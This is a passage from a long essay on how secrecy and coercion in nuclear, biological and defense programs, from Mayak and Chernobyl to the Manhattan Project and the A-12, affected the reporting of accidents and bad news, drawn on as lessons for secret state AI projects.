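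Frontier AI work includes both kinds of task. A government could probably frighten capable engineers into training a model that reaches a certain score, but it would have much more trouble getting them to report that the score was misleading. The Soviet atomic project produced a working bomb, but the Mayak plant, which made its plutonium, had a record of accidents that the 1949 test did not reveal.

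## Accident records from closed Soviet nuclear and biological sites

Mayak made plutonium in a closed town in the Urals, and its accidents were state secrets for decades. After the Cold War, American and Russian safety specialists went through the original Russian notes and questioned people who remembered the events. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) published the results in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*.

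A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. When an atom of plutonium or enriched uranium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small amount of material, most neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. With enough material in a compact shape, each split causes at least one more, so the reaction sustains itself. In a processing plant, this usually produces a burst of radiation, not a large explosion. The radiation can kill someone standing beside a vessel without damaging the vessel.

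Most of these accidents involved liquids. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, so a chain reaction in solution needs much less plutonium than one in dry metal. Narrow vessels are safer than wide ones because more neutrons escape through the sides. Workers at a plant with wide vessels are safe only if they know how much plutonium each one contains.

### An unrecorded transfer in 1953

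On March 15, 1953, ten days after Stalin's death, two Mayak operators emptied vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18. The log showed vessel 18 as empty, but somebody had already put five liters of solution from vessel 1 into it without recording it.

| | Volume (liters) | Plutonium (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| **Total according to the log** | 26 | 624 |
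| Unrecorded solution from vessel 1 | 5 | 224 |
| **Actual total** | 31 | 848 |
| Needed for a chain reaction | 30 | 825 |

The last row comes from investigators' later experiments and calculations. By their figures, the planned transfer would have stayed below the danger point but exceeded the plant's limit of 500 grams per vessel. Staff were already ignoring that limit and a rule that vessels 2 and 4 must always stay empty.

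The operator beside vessel 18 saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot. The two men moved the solution back to vessel 4, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and carried on with their shift. The building had no radiation alarm, and nobody had trained them to recognize a criticality accident. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the two men expected no harm to their health and chose not to report what they had seen. An investigation began only when the operator who had stood beside the vessel fell ill two days later. He lost both legs and died 35 years later.

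Someone failed to record a transfer, and the operators then failed to notice the problem and report it. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the operators' silence to ignorance and give no sign that the men were afraid. Fear is a more plausible explanation for the missing log entry than for that silence, or at least for why no one later admitted making the transfer, since investigators never found out who had made it or when. But whoever made it may simply have forgotten to log it.

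### What Mayak did with the warning

Mayak was slow to act on this accident. Four years later, another of its buildings also had no criticality alarm, and the operators there had no training in the danger. In April 1957, uranium built up unseen in a vessel in that building. The rules let operators start a new batch if the uranium coming out was within 5 percent of what had gone in. A batch could contain up to 800 grams, so up to 40 grams could go missing each time, and fewer than 100 such losses would add up to three kilograms. Investigators later found 3.06 kilograms in the vessel. One operator died and five other people suffered radiation sickness.

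The plant then set up a laboratory to measure how much solution its vessels could safely hold. On January 2, 1958, the experimenters were supposed to drain a large vessel into small bottles. To save time, three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the rest. The solution changed shape as they moved it, and their bodies reflected escaping neutrons back into it. All three died within a week, and a colleague standing 2.5 meters away later went blind. The experimenters knew about criticality, so ignorance explains this accident less well than the one in 1953.

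By December 1965 the plant was much better prepared. An operator phoned the plant's laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was mistakenly given the figure for batch 1826. He recorded 0.32 percent when the true figure was 44 percent, and the resulting overload caused 11 bursts of radiation. But alarms sounded, everyone left, and nobody received a serious dose. McLaughlin and colleagues also report that nearly all the processing vessels in Russia had unsafe shapes before the first accident, and that plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them by 1968. So a secret program can correct a dangerous design without outside pressure, though Mayak took 15 years to do it and five workers died in such accidents during that time.

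### The supervisor who went back in 1968

The last of those deaths followed an accident on December 10, 1968. A Mayak shift supervisor had a tank sampled and learned that it held about 480 grams of plutonium, above its limit of 400. He ordered two more samples, which showed a layer of organic solvent floating on the solution. The solvent had leaked in from a nearby research project and was absorbing plutonium. Before the laboratory had analyzed the new samples, he had two operators siphon off the solvent with a glass bottle and rubber hoses and pour it into a 60-liter vessel. The rules forbade such improvised equipment. The vessel ended up with about 1.5 kilograms of plutonium, three times the first estimate for the whole tank.

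At 10:35 p.m. the operator emptying the bottle saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat. The alarm sounded and everyone went to an underground tunnel, where the radiation control supervisor told them not to go back. The shift supervisor insisted on returning. The radiation control supervisor went with him until the readings rose, then forbade him to go farther. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving and went in alone. He seems to have tried to move the vessel or pour its contents into a floor drain. He set off another burst of radiation and died about a month later.

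Nobody knows why the supervisor went back. He may have wanted to make the building safe, or to get rid of evidence of the forbidden equipment. McLaughlin and colleagues write that at least one death resulted from a supervisor's "excessive concern" to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They don't name the accident, but this one fits the description. If they meant this one, their remark explains why the supervisor improvised, but not why he later deceived a colleague to return.

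Unlike the operators in 1953, the supervisor had noticed the problem and had it measured. Reporting failed when he tried to fix the exceeded limit himself instead of stopping work and telling his superiors. Drawing on such cases, McLaughlin and colleagues, specialists from both countries who had studied every known case, recommend that policies encourage staff to report their own process upsets and that managers err on the side of "learning more, not punishing more". But they also admit that the accident records seldom reported what operators had been thinking, so the evidence about fear is limited.

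Workers who were not coerced made similar mistakes. In June 1958, at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, a supervisor twice found uranium solution where it did not belong. Accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement at the end of the shift, and the log contained no record of it. The leaking solution caused an accident that day, and seven people received significant doses of radiation. In September 1999, workers at a commercial fuel plant in Japan poured uranium solution into a vessel of the wrong shape, and two of them died of radiation exposure within seven months. That plant was neither secret nor coercive, but its managers and the regulator had assumed that such an accident could not happen.

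### Why the counts are not rates

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 criticality accidents at processing plants, of which 13 happened in Russia, seven in the United States, one in Britain and one in Japan. Comparing how dangerous Soviet and American plants were requires accident rates. If Soviet plants handled twice as much material in similar vessels, the risk per kilogram would have been about the same in both countries. McLaughlin and colleagues do not give the amount of material or the number of operations for each country.

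The counts also depend on detection. Outsiders know of the 1953 accident because a man fell ill, and a weaker burst in the same building might have left no trace. Disclosure affects the counts too. The previous edition of the review, published in 1989, covered eight accidents at processing plants, seven of them American and none Soviet.

The trend over time is more informative than the totals. In both countries, accidents peaked at about one a year around 1960, when production was growing quickly, then fell to about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer vessels, specialist staff and more attention from managers. If coercion or secrecy had prevented all learning, the Soviet figures should not have fallen. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of coercion or secrecy, because both countries kept their weapons plants secret and Soviet workers were under less threat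 in 1965 than in 1953.

### The explosion near Kyshtym

Mayak's worst accident was a chemical explosion in a tank of liquid radioactive waste on September 29, 1957. The tank's cooling had failed, and faulty instruments gave the staff no warning. The waste dried out, heated up and blew off the tank's concrete lid. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own town did not appear on maps.

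A radioactive plume spread for about 300 kilometers. The authorities evacuated the nearest villages within days but left many other people in place for months. They eventually resettled more than 10,000 people, mostly without telling them the real reason.

Staff at the plant failed to notice the problem, and the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev and some American scientists then supported it with evidence from the Soviet Union's own ecology journals, which had published studies of fish, plants and soil in heavily contaminated areas without saying where the contamination came from.

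American secrecy also delayed the warning. CIA files released in 1977 showed that the agency had received reports years earlier of a serious accident near Kyshtym and had not made them public. Plants in other countries also stored hot liquid waste in tanks, and their engineers could have used the information.

### A known flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

The RBMK, a large Soviet power reactor, had two flaws that mattered at Chernobyl. First, under some conditions, more steam in the core increased the power, which produced still more steam. Second, lowering the control rods, which was meant to slow or stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite, and when a rod was fully raised, there was water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so during an emergency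 shutdown, power in the lower part of the core could rise before the absorbing part arrived.

Soviet specialists knew about both flaws before the disaster. The best evidence is in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which reprints a report by a commission of the Soviet safety regulator led by Nikolai Shteynberg. He had worked at Chernobyl, so he knew the plant well but may also have sympathized with its operators.

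The first clear warning came in November 1975, when an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The following year a government commission recommended further study of whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate, and scientists at the Kurchatov Institute argued for a faster one. Shteynberg's commission took this as a sign that insiders understood the reactor's design was at fault. The people who ran RBMKs did not learn the real causes. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power, so the warning had to pass between two organizations that rarely shared information.

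Nuclear Engineering International explains that after the Leningrad accident, Chernobyl's operators received a new rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core or shut the reactor down. They thought its purpose was to spread power evenly. They did not know that having too few rods in the core also made the steam problem worse and left the emergency system too weak to respond quickly, so they couldn't judge how dangerous it was to break the rule.

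The rod flaw became known in late 1983, when physicists measured it during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. They recorded it and proposed remedies. The institute that supervised the reactor's science called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that closer analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but no limit followed. According to the IAEA, "apparently the matter was forgotten".

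The two warnings failed at different steps. After Leningrad, officials did not share the cause with the people who needed it, and the recommended improvements to the shutdown system were not made. After Ignalina, specialists recorded the flaw and reported it to others, including the chief designer, who told other plants, but the necessary action did not follow. Fear of reporting can't explain this, since the physicists put their warnings in writing. The IAEA's advisory group found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

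On April 26, 1986, Chernobyl's operators ran a test at much lower power than planned, with almost all the control rods raised. The advisory group thinks the emergency shutdown was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though it says nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power. Within a month and a half, Soviet authorities announced their main technical fixes, which included keeping the rods partly lowered. Shteynberg's commission took this speed as further evidence that the designers had already known what was wrong.

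The account Soviet experts gave in Vienna that August was only partly candid. The authorities admitted the steam problem, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but they left out the rod flaw and placed most of the blame on the operators. The advisory group found this account plausible and largely repeated it in the 1986 report that introduced the term "safety culture". Western analysts later struggled to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders could correct the account because they had enough data to see that it did not fully explain the surge.

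INSAG-7 withdrew several accusations against the operators. For example, the Soviet experts had said that rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The advisory group still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was already in an abnormal state. It also noted that the Soviet Union had not acted on the publicly available lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. More openness about Leningrad would have helped Chernobyl's staff only if their managers had been willing to use the information.

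### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. At least 66 people died. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the military did not reveal the nature of the outbreak even to local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless patients quickly get the right antibiotics, so the health authorities needed the warning before any inquiry could be completed.

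The cause inside the facility is less certain. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons program who later moved to the United States, said a technician removed a clogged filter and left a note about it. He said the shift supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, so the next shift saw nothing wrong and started the machinery. The story closely resembles that of the missing log entry at Mayak. But Alibek was not there, and he dates the error to a Friday, while later research points to a release on the following Monday.

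The KGB also removed hospital records held outside the facility, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. They and their colleagues published the evidence in 1993, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that it pointed to inhaled spores. The biologist Matthew Meselson had earlier found the Soviet explanation, which blamed contaminated meat, plausible. As in Vienna, an outside expert had accepted a false account while the state controlled most of the evidence.

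Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then traced where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat could have killed both people and animals, but it would not explain why the deaths fell along a line downwind of the facility.

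This is strong evidence of where the anthrax came from, and it took 15 years to assemble. The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab* reports that officials had defended the other explanations for ten years. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest warning to local doctors might have exposed an illegal program. Few secret AI projects would have as much to hide, but the people running a project that had broken an international AI agreement would have the same reason to keep quiet about an accident.

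### False alarms and weapon accidents

Records of Soviet accidents with nuclear weapons are even sparser. For *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) had almost no official documents and relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

On January 13, 1978, the commander of an early-warning radar in the Far East ran training data on the live computer as a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The data simulated a missile attack from China and set off a false alarm that reached the General Staff. The army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. The commander could have prevented the alarm by calling his superiors beforehand. In March 1979 the system again mistook harmless data for a real attack, this time data from a calibration. The military may not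 have learned from the first incident, but the two errors were different enough that it may have fixed one and missed the other.

In September 1983 the reporting chain worked better. A satellite system wrongly reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could not have hidden the alarm, because the computer had already sent it up the chain, but he still had to say that a new and important system was wrong. A high-level commission then found that the software had misread unusual lighting conditions. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping up the log during the emergency.

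Secrecy can also block a warning after it has reached the right government. In January 1995 Norway launched a large research rocket, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible threat. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar crew. If so, ordinary bureaucracy may explain the failure to share it within Russia as well as secrecy does.

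Few accidents with the weapons themselves are known. The Soviet Union lost three submarines carrying 25 nuclear weapons, and two armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. Podvig found no recorded accidents with shorter-range weapons, even though the military moved thousands of them back to Russia as the Soviet Union collapsed. The low number may be a real achievement, since a dedicated branch of the military handled the warheads. Soviet bombers also had fewer chances to crash with nuclear weapons because, unlike American bombers, they did not patrol with them on board.

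But missing records would also produce a low count. In a 2026 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig mentions hearing of a torpedo or cruise missile that launched by accident during loading and crossed a bay. He left it out of the paper because he could not find a documented account. Even the year of a well-known accident is uncertain. A missile exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka, and its nuclear warhead landed in the water. The paper dates this to September 1977 and the post to September 1976.

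## Secret programs with free staff in the United States and Britain

American and British weapons programs are better evidence of what secrecy does by itself than Soviet programs, where secrecy nearly always came with fear. Most American and British staff could resign, and nobody sent them to a labor camp for a mistake. They still faced threats if they disclosed secrets. Bill Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943, risked imprisonment if he called uranium anything but its codename, "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. That threat didn't apply to admitting errors.

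### Two policies in one project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir. If each person knew only what the job required, a spy or a careless talker could give away only one piece of the project. Groves also thought compartmentalization made people more efficient, because they would "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity about other people's work.

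J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that physicists could not solve the bomb's problems unless they could discuss them with each other. He and Groves compromised by gathering the designers at one remote site, where guards and mail censors kept information in while the scientists talked fairly freely. The scientists could attend a regular colloquium about progress and difficulties across the laboratory, which Groves disliked but allowed. Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned after about six weeks, largely because of the remaining security rules.

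Oak Ridge followed Groves's rule much more strictly. Its plants separated uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew this but not how a bomb worked, and most workers below them did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that when Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring its uranium, Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and see what was wrong. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

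When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They said they would. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium when the uranium is in solution. The same hazard later killed workers at Mayak.

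Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall. Someone who checked only one of the rooms might have seen nothing wrong. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed after thinking about it for five minutes.

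Oak Ridge's engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman returned a few months later, he pointed to a blueprint symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The symbol did represent a valve, and the engineers found they had missed a problem.

Feynman told these stories about 30 years later, in a comic talk with himself as the hero. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but his claim that the plant would have blown up is probably too strong, since such an accident was more likely to kill people nearby. Still, in his account, the workers could not report the hazard because they did not know it was one, although it was elementary knowledge at Los Alamos. Fear had nothing to do with this failure.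 The workers were hiding nothing, and the secret had real military value. Correcting the problem took only months after Segrè saw the plant. No American processing plant had a criticality accident until the one at Y-12 in 1958, which suggests that the warning did some good.

Feynman also described a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. The Army had picked them for their engineering ability but had not told them what the numbers they were punching into cards were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also found a quicker way to fix errors. Once they understood how a mistake spread from card to card, they could recalculate a small group of cards around it instead of starting again.

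This is a small natural experiment on secrecy, because the men were still soldiers under orders when their work improved. But Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising them, and the group began running several problems at once. These changes may explain much of the gain in speed. The new method of correcting errors is better evidence that knowing the purpose of their work helped the men.

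### Frank debate behind the fence

Los Alamos shows that secrecy from outsiders can coexist with open argument inside. Richard Feynman joined the project before he had his doctorate. He told Hans Bethe, a much more senior physicist, that some of Bethe's ideas were crazy, and Bethe made him a group leader. People there still deferred to famous colleagues. When Niels Bohr visited, he asked to speak to Feynman first because, according to Bohr's son, everyone else agreed with whatever Bohr said.

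The laboratory also accepted very bad news quickly. One of its two main bomb designs fired one piece of plutonium into another, like a shell in a gun. In spring 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium from the project's reactors released too many neutrons on its own, so the bomb would react too early and fizzle. Oppenheimer dropped the design that July and reorganized the laboratory around a harder method, implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory tested it successfully a year later. Segrè did not have to fight to be heard, partly because a repeatable measurement is hard to dismiss and everyone wanted a bomb that worked.

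Open discussion did not prevent fatal accidents. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin understood criticality well, but both died after accidents with the same piece of plutonium, nine months apart in 1945 and 1946. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after the second accident. Open discussion also had less effect on policy. The Chicago scientists who opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan in the Franck report and the Szilard petition had much less influence than scientists who found technical faults.

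The best argument for Groves's compartmentalization is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who gave the Soviet Union the implosion design. But Fuchs worked on implosion, so even strict compartmentalization would have let him see much of what he betrayed. A state AI project would face the same tradeoff, because telling more staff what a model can do would help them recognize errors but also give a spy more to steal.

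### Keeping human experiments from the public

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the American nuclear program in January 1947. That April one of its officials, Colonel O. G. Haywood, wrote to Oak Ridge about medical experiments on people, telling staff not to release documents that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The instruction became widely known through the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had created in 1994.

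Haywood's stated reason for secrecy was not to keep military information from an enemy. The experiments included injecting plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947, mostly without their informed consent. The researchers wanted to learn how the body excretes plutonium so they could protect workers who handled it.

Officials at Oak Ridge applied similar reasoning to ordinary safety information. In another memo from the period, they described papers on contamination and "process hazards to employees" as prejudicial to the government's interests because publishing them would encourage insurance claims and make labor relations harder. They proposed that the commission's insurance branch review such papers before declassification. Officials could therefore keep an engineer's honest account of a hazard secret because it might help an injured colleague make a claim.

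Doctors, laboratory managers and commission officials all knew about the experiments. In 1947 the commission adopted rules requiring consent and some prospect of benefit to the patient, but it seems to have done little to tell researchers about them. Some officials acted on the ethical problem, while others hid the evidence. Insiders may have corrected their own practice fairly soon, but the commission began telling surviving plutonium patients the truth only in 1974, nearly three decades after the experiments. The public did not learn most of the patients' names until 1993.

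### Windscale and the missing report

Eleven days after the explosion near Kyshtym, a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale, in northwest England. Operators had been heating its graphite core to release the energy that builds up when neutrons strike graphite. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) reports that the fire released so much radioactive iodine that the authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometers.

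The Atomic Energy Authority, which owned the reactor, appointed a committee led by Sir William Penney, who had directed the development of Britain's first atomic bomb. Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament, lists its other members as a senior Authority scientist and two professors who advised the Authority on engineering. The *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* records that the committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, and the Authority received its findings on October 28, 18 days after the fire. The committee was far from independent, but it identified the failings clearly. Secrecy may have helped, since witnesses could discuss technical mistakes without being quoted in the newspapers.

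Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then withheld the full report. He was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and Daxue Sun quotes him writing privately that publication might "put in jeopardy our chance" of getting Congress to agree. Sun adds that Macmillan recalled every copy. The cooperation resumed in 1958. Secrecy had protected Britain's reputation for competence, but that reputation also had military value. The case suggests that officials can't always easily separate legitimate secrets from embarrassing ones.

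Macmillan publicly acknowledged the accident. According to Hansard, he told Parliament on November 8 that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information", and he published a less technical version of the report. He also asked Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist, to lead three committees on the technical lessons and on weaknesses in the Authority's organization. The Authority never restarted the damaged reactor and also shut down its twin.

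The people who could fix the reactors had the full report within three weeks, so secrecy did little to delay them. Outsiders could not read it until 1988, but by then their scrutiny had already improved an official estimate of the harm. Macmillan had told Parliament there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone. In 1983 an outside researcher pointed out that an official study had overlooked polonium, which the reactor produced for use in bombs. Government radiation advisers then raised their estimate of eventual cancer deaths from about 20 to just over 30.

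One member of Parliament asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that practically all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. A government that merged its AI developers would have the same difficulty finding qualified investigators outside the project.

### Bad news about the A-12

The US Navy planned the A-12 as a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access program from the beginning, so even people with security clearances could get information about it only if they were on an approved list. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it for no more than about $4.8 billion.

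In early 1989 Debbie D'Angelo, the program's lead cost analyst, warned the program manager, Captain Larry Elberfeld, that costs would pass the ceiling if performance kept getting worse, according to IMA's *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a case study for management accountants that draws on the Navy's inquiry. By July she expected costs to exceed the ceiling by more than $200 million. Elberfeld kept sending lower figures to his superiors. Her office made this easier by allowing only the lowest estimate she could justify in her written reports, although she also gave him higher ones.

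Tom Hafer, a budget analyst for the secretary of defense, learned of the problem that August, when he visited a factory and found that workers had finished less than half of the tooling. He sent the program office about six pages of questions. Because of the special access rules, he could read the answers only at the office, without taking notes. D'Angelo was under orders not to discuss her data with him, but when he told her what he had worked out, she nodded slightly. His draft warning put the overrun at $500 million or more, but officials withdrew it after the Navy and others in the Pentagon objected.

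In March 1990 Gary Christle, who had spent years analyzing contract costs at the Pentagon, got his first access to the contractors' monthly reports on the A-12, which the Pentagon had been storing under special access rules. He compared them with the records of earlier aircraft. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) found that it took him a day or two to conclude that the program would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion and finish at least a year late.

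Secrecy had kept Christle, a capable reviewer, from seeing this for months, and it still weakened his warning after he was given access. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on April 4 and preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors. Betti thought Christle knew his subject but was "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new because the secrecy rules had kept him out. On April 26 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the program would go ahead. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors admitted that they could not meet the price, the schedule or some of the specifications.

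Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led the inquiry that followed. His team concluded that existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) adds that the contractors' cost systems were excellent and their analysts reported the trends correctly, but that one admiral suppressed the bad figures to avoid jeopardizing the program's approval. Abba worked for Christle and plainly admired him. The Inspector General instead examined the defense secretary's office and found no evidence that anyone there had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate.

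Aviation Week (1990) reported that investigators gave several examples of special access rules that hindered or blocked oversight. In one case, government cost reviewers visiting General Dynamics had to leave their notes with the company for a security check. One set disappeared, and the company then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

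Much of this secrecy was unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service (1989) noted that Congress had already declared that releasing unclassified data on the aircraft would not harm national security. The designers had good reason to hide how the aircraft avoided radar, but cost reviewers could have seen that the program was running out of money without knowing those details.

Secrecy was one of several causes, and not clearly the main one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* listed it alongside optimistic contractors, a program manager who kept saying the aircraft was on track, and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that suppressed realistic estimates. The cost researcher David Christensen later found that defense programs in general understated their final costs. An open A-12 program would probably have been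 too optimistic as well, but Christle's office routinely reviewed large contracts and would have had a chance to notice the problem sooner.

Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, about two years after D'Angelo's first warning. By then the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion, according to GAO (1991), the auditing arm of Congress. Betti resigned, and the Navy disciplined several officers. D'Angelo and Hafer received lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators, while Christle received a medal. All three were free employees who had given accurate warnings. But Christle worked for senior managers who had asked for his analysis, and that probably protected him more than any formal rule did.

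### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan found that people in the command of American nuclear forces were similarly reluctant to pass on bad news. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* tested two theories against declassified records and interviews. According to one, organizations can run dangerous systems with almost no accidents if they use backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. According to the other, which Sagan found more convincing, complicated systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody expected, and people's interest in avoiding blame makes it harder to learn from those failures.

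During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a test tape for a real attack and reported that a missile was about to hit Florida.

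In November 1979 test data again appeared as a real attack, this time in the main American warning system. The equipment had changed completely since 1962, but the military had still not learned to keep test data away from live warning systems. Newspapers soon reported the 1979 alarm, and Congress investigated after two more false alarms in June 1980. The military built a separate site for testing. Publicity may have sped this up, though three false alarms in seven months would have worried commanders anyway.

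Sagan also found a danger that planners seem to have missed. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs circled the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that their crews could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once and concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. The United States ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons soon afterward. A similar bomber had scattered its bombs over Spain two years earlier, and the United States could not keep either crash secret from the country where it happened.

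Secrecy about these forces protected real military information, including how quickly they could respond, but it also protected commanders from awkward questions about their procedures. The military recorded the incidents in its own classified histories, which gave Sagan some of his best evidence. Other units that could have used the lessons often did not hear about the incidents, and the public waited up to 30 years to learn of them.

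No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and in several of Sagan's cases somebody caught the error within minutes. His collection of near-accidents can't show how many other problems crews reported and fixed without trouble. Secrecy alone also can't explain the slow learning he found, because the Navy's submarine force was equally secretive and overhauled its safety rules within months of losing a submarine in 1963.

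## What happened to dissenters and whistleblowers in classified work

The two analysts who first warned about the A-12's costs got lower performance ratings. Others who objected inside American nuclear and intelligence programs lost far more, though some lost very little, and being right did not reliably protect them.

### Objections to the atomic and hydrogen bombs

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They argued that other countries could build their own bombs within a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island.

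Franck went through official channels, taking the report to Washington with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work. They left it with the staff of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton added a note saying the report had overlooked the lives a quick victory might save. Days later Compton, Oppenheimer and two other senior scientists told Stimson they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

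Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck report, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the final version in July. Szilard sent it through Compton to obey the security rules. It reached Groves, who held it until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The scientists were right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have ended the war. Groves had long kept Szilard under surveillance. When Szilard wanted to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it and warned that he could lose his job if he published it. But the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had also signed the Franck report, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961.

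Oppenheimer himself dissented over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build one. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, and feared a weapon that could wipe out whole populations. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Calculations soon showed that the design would not work, as the committee had suspected, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found another that did.

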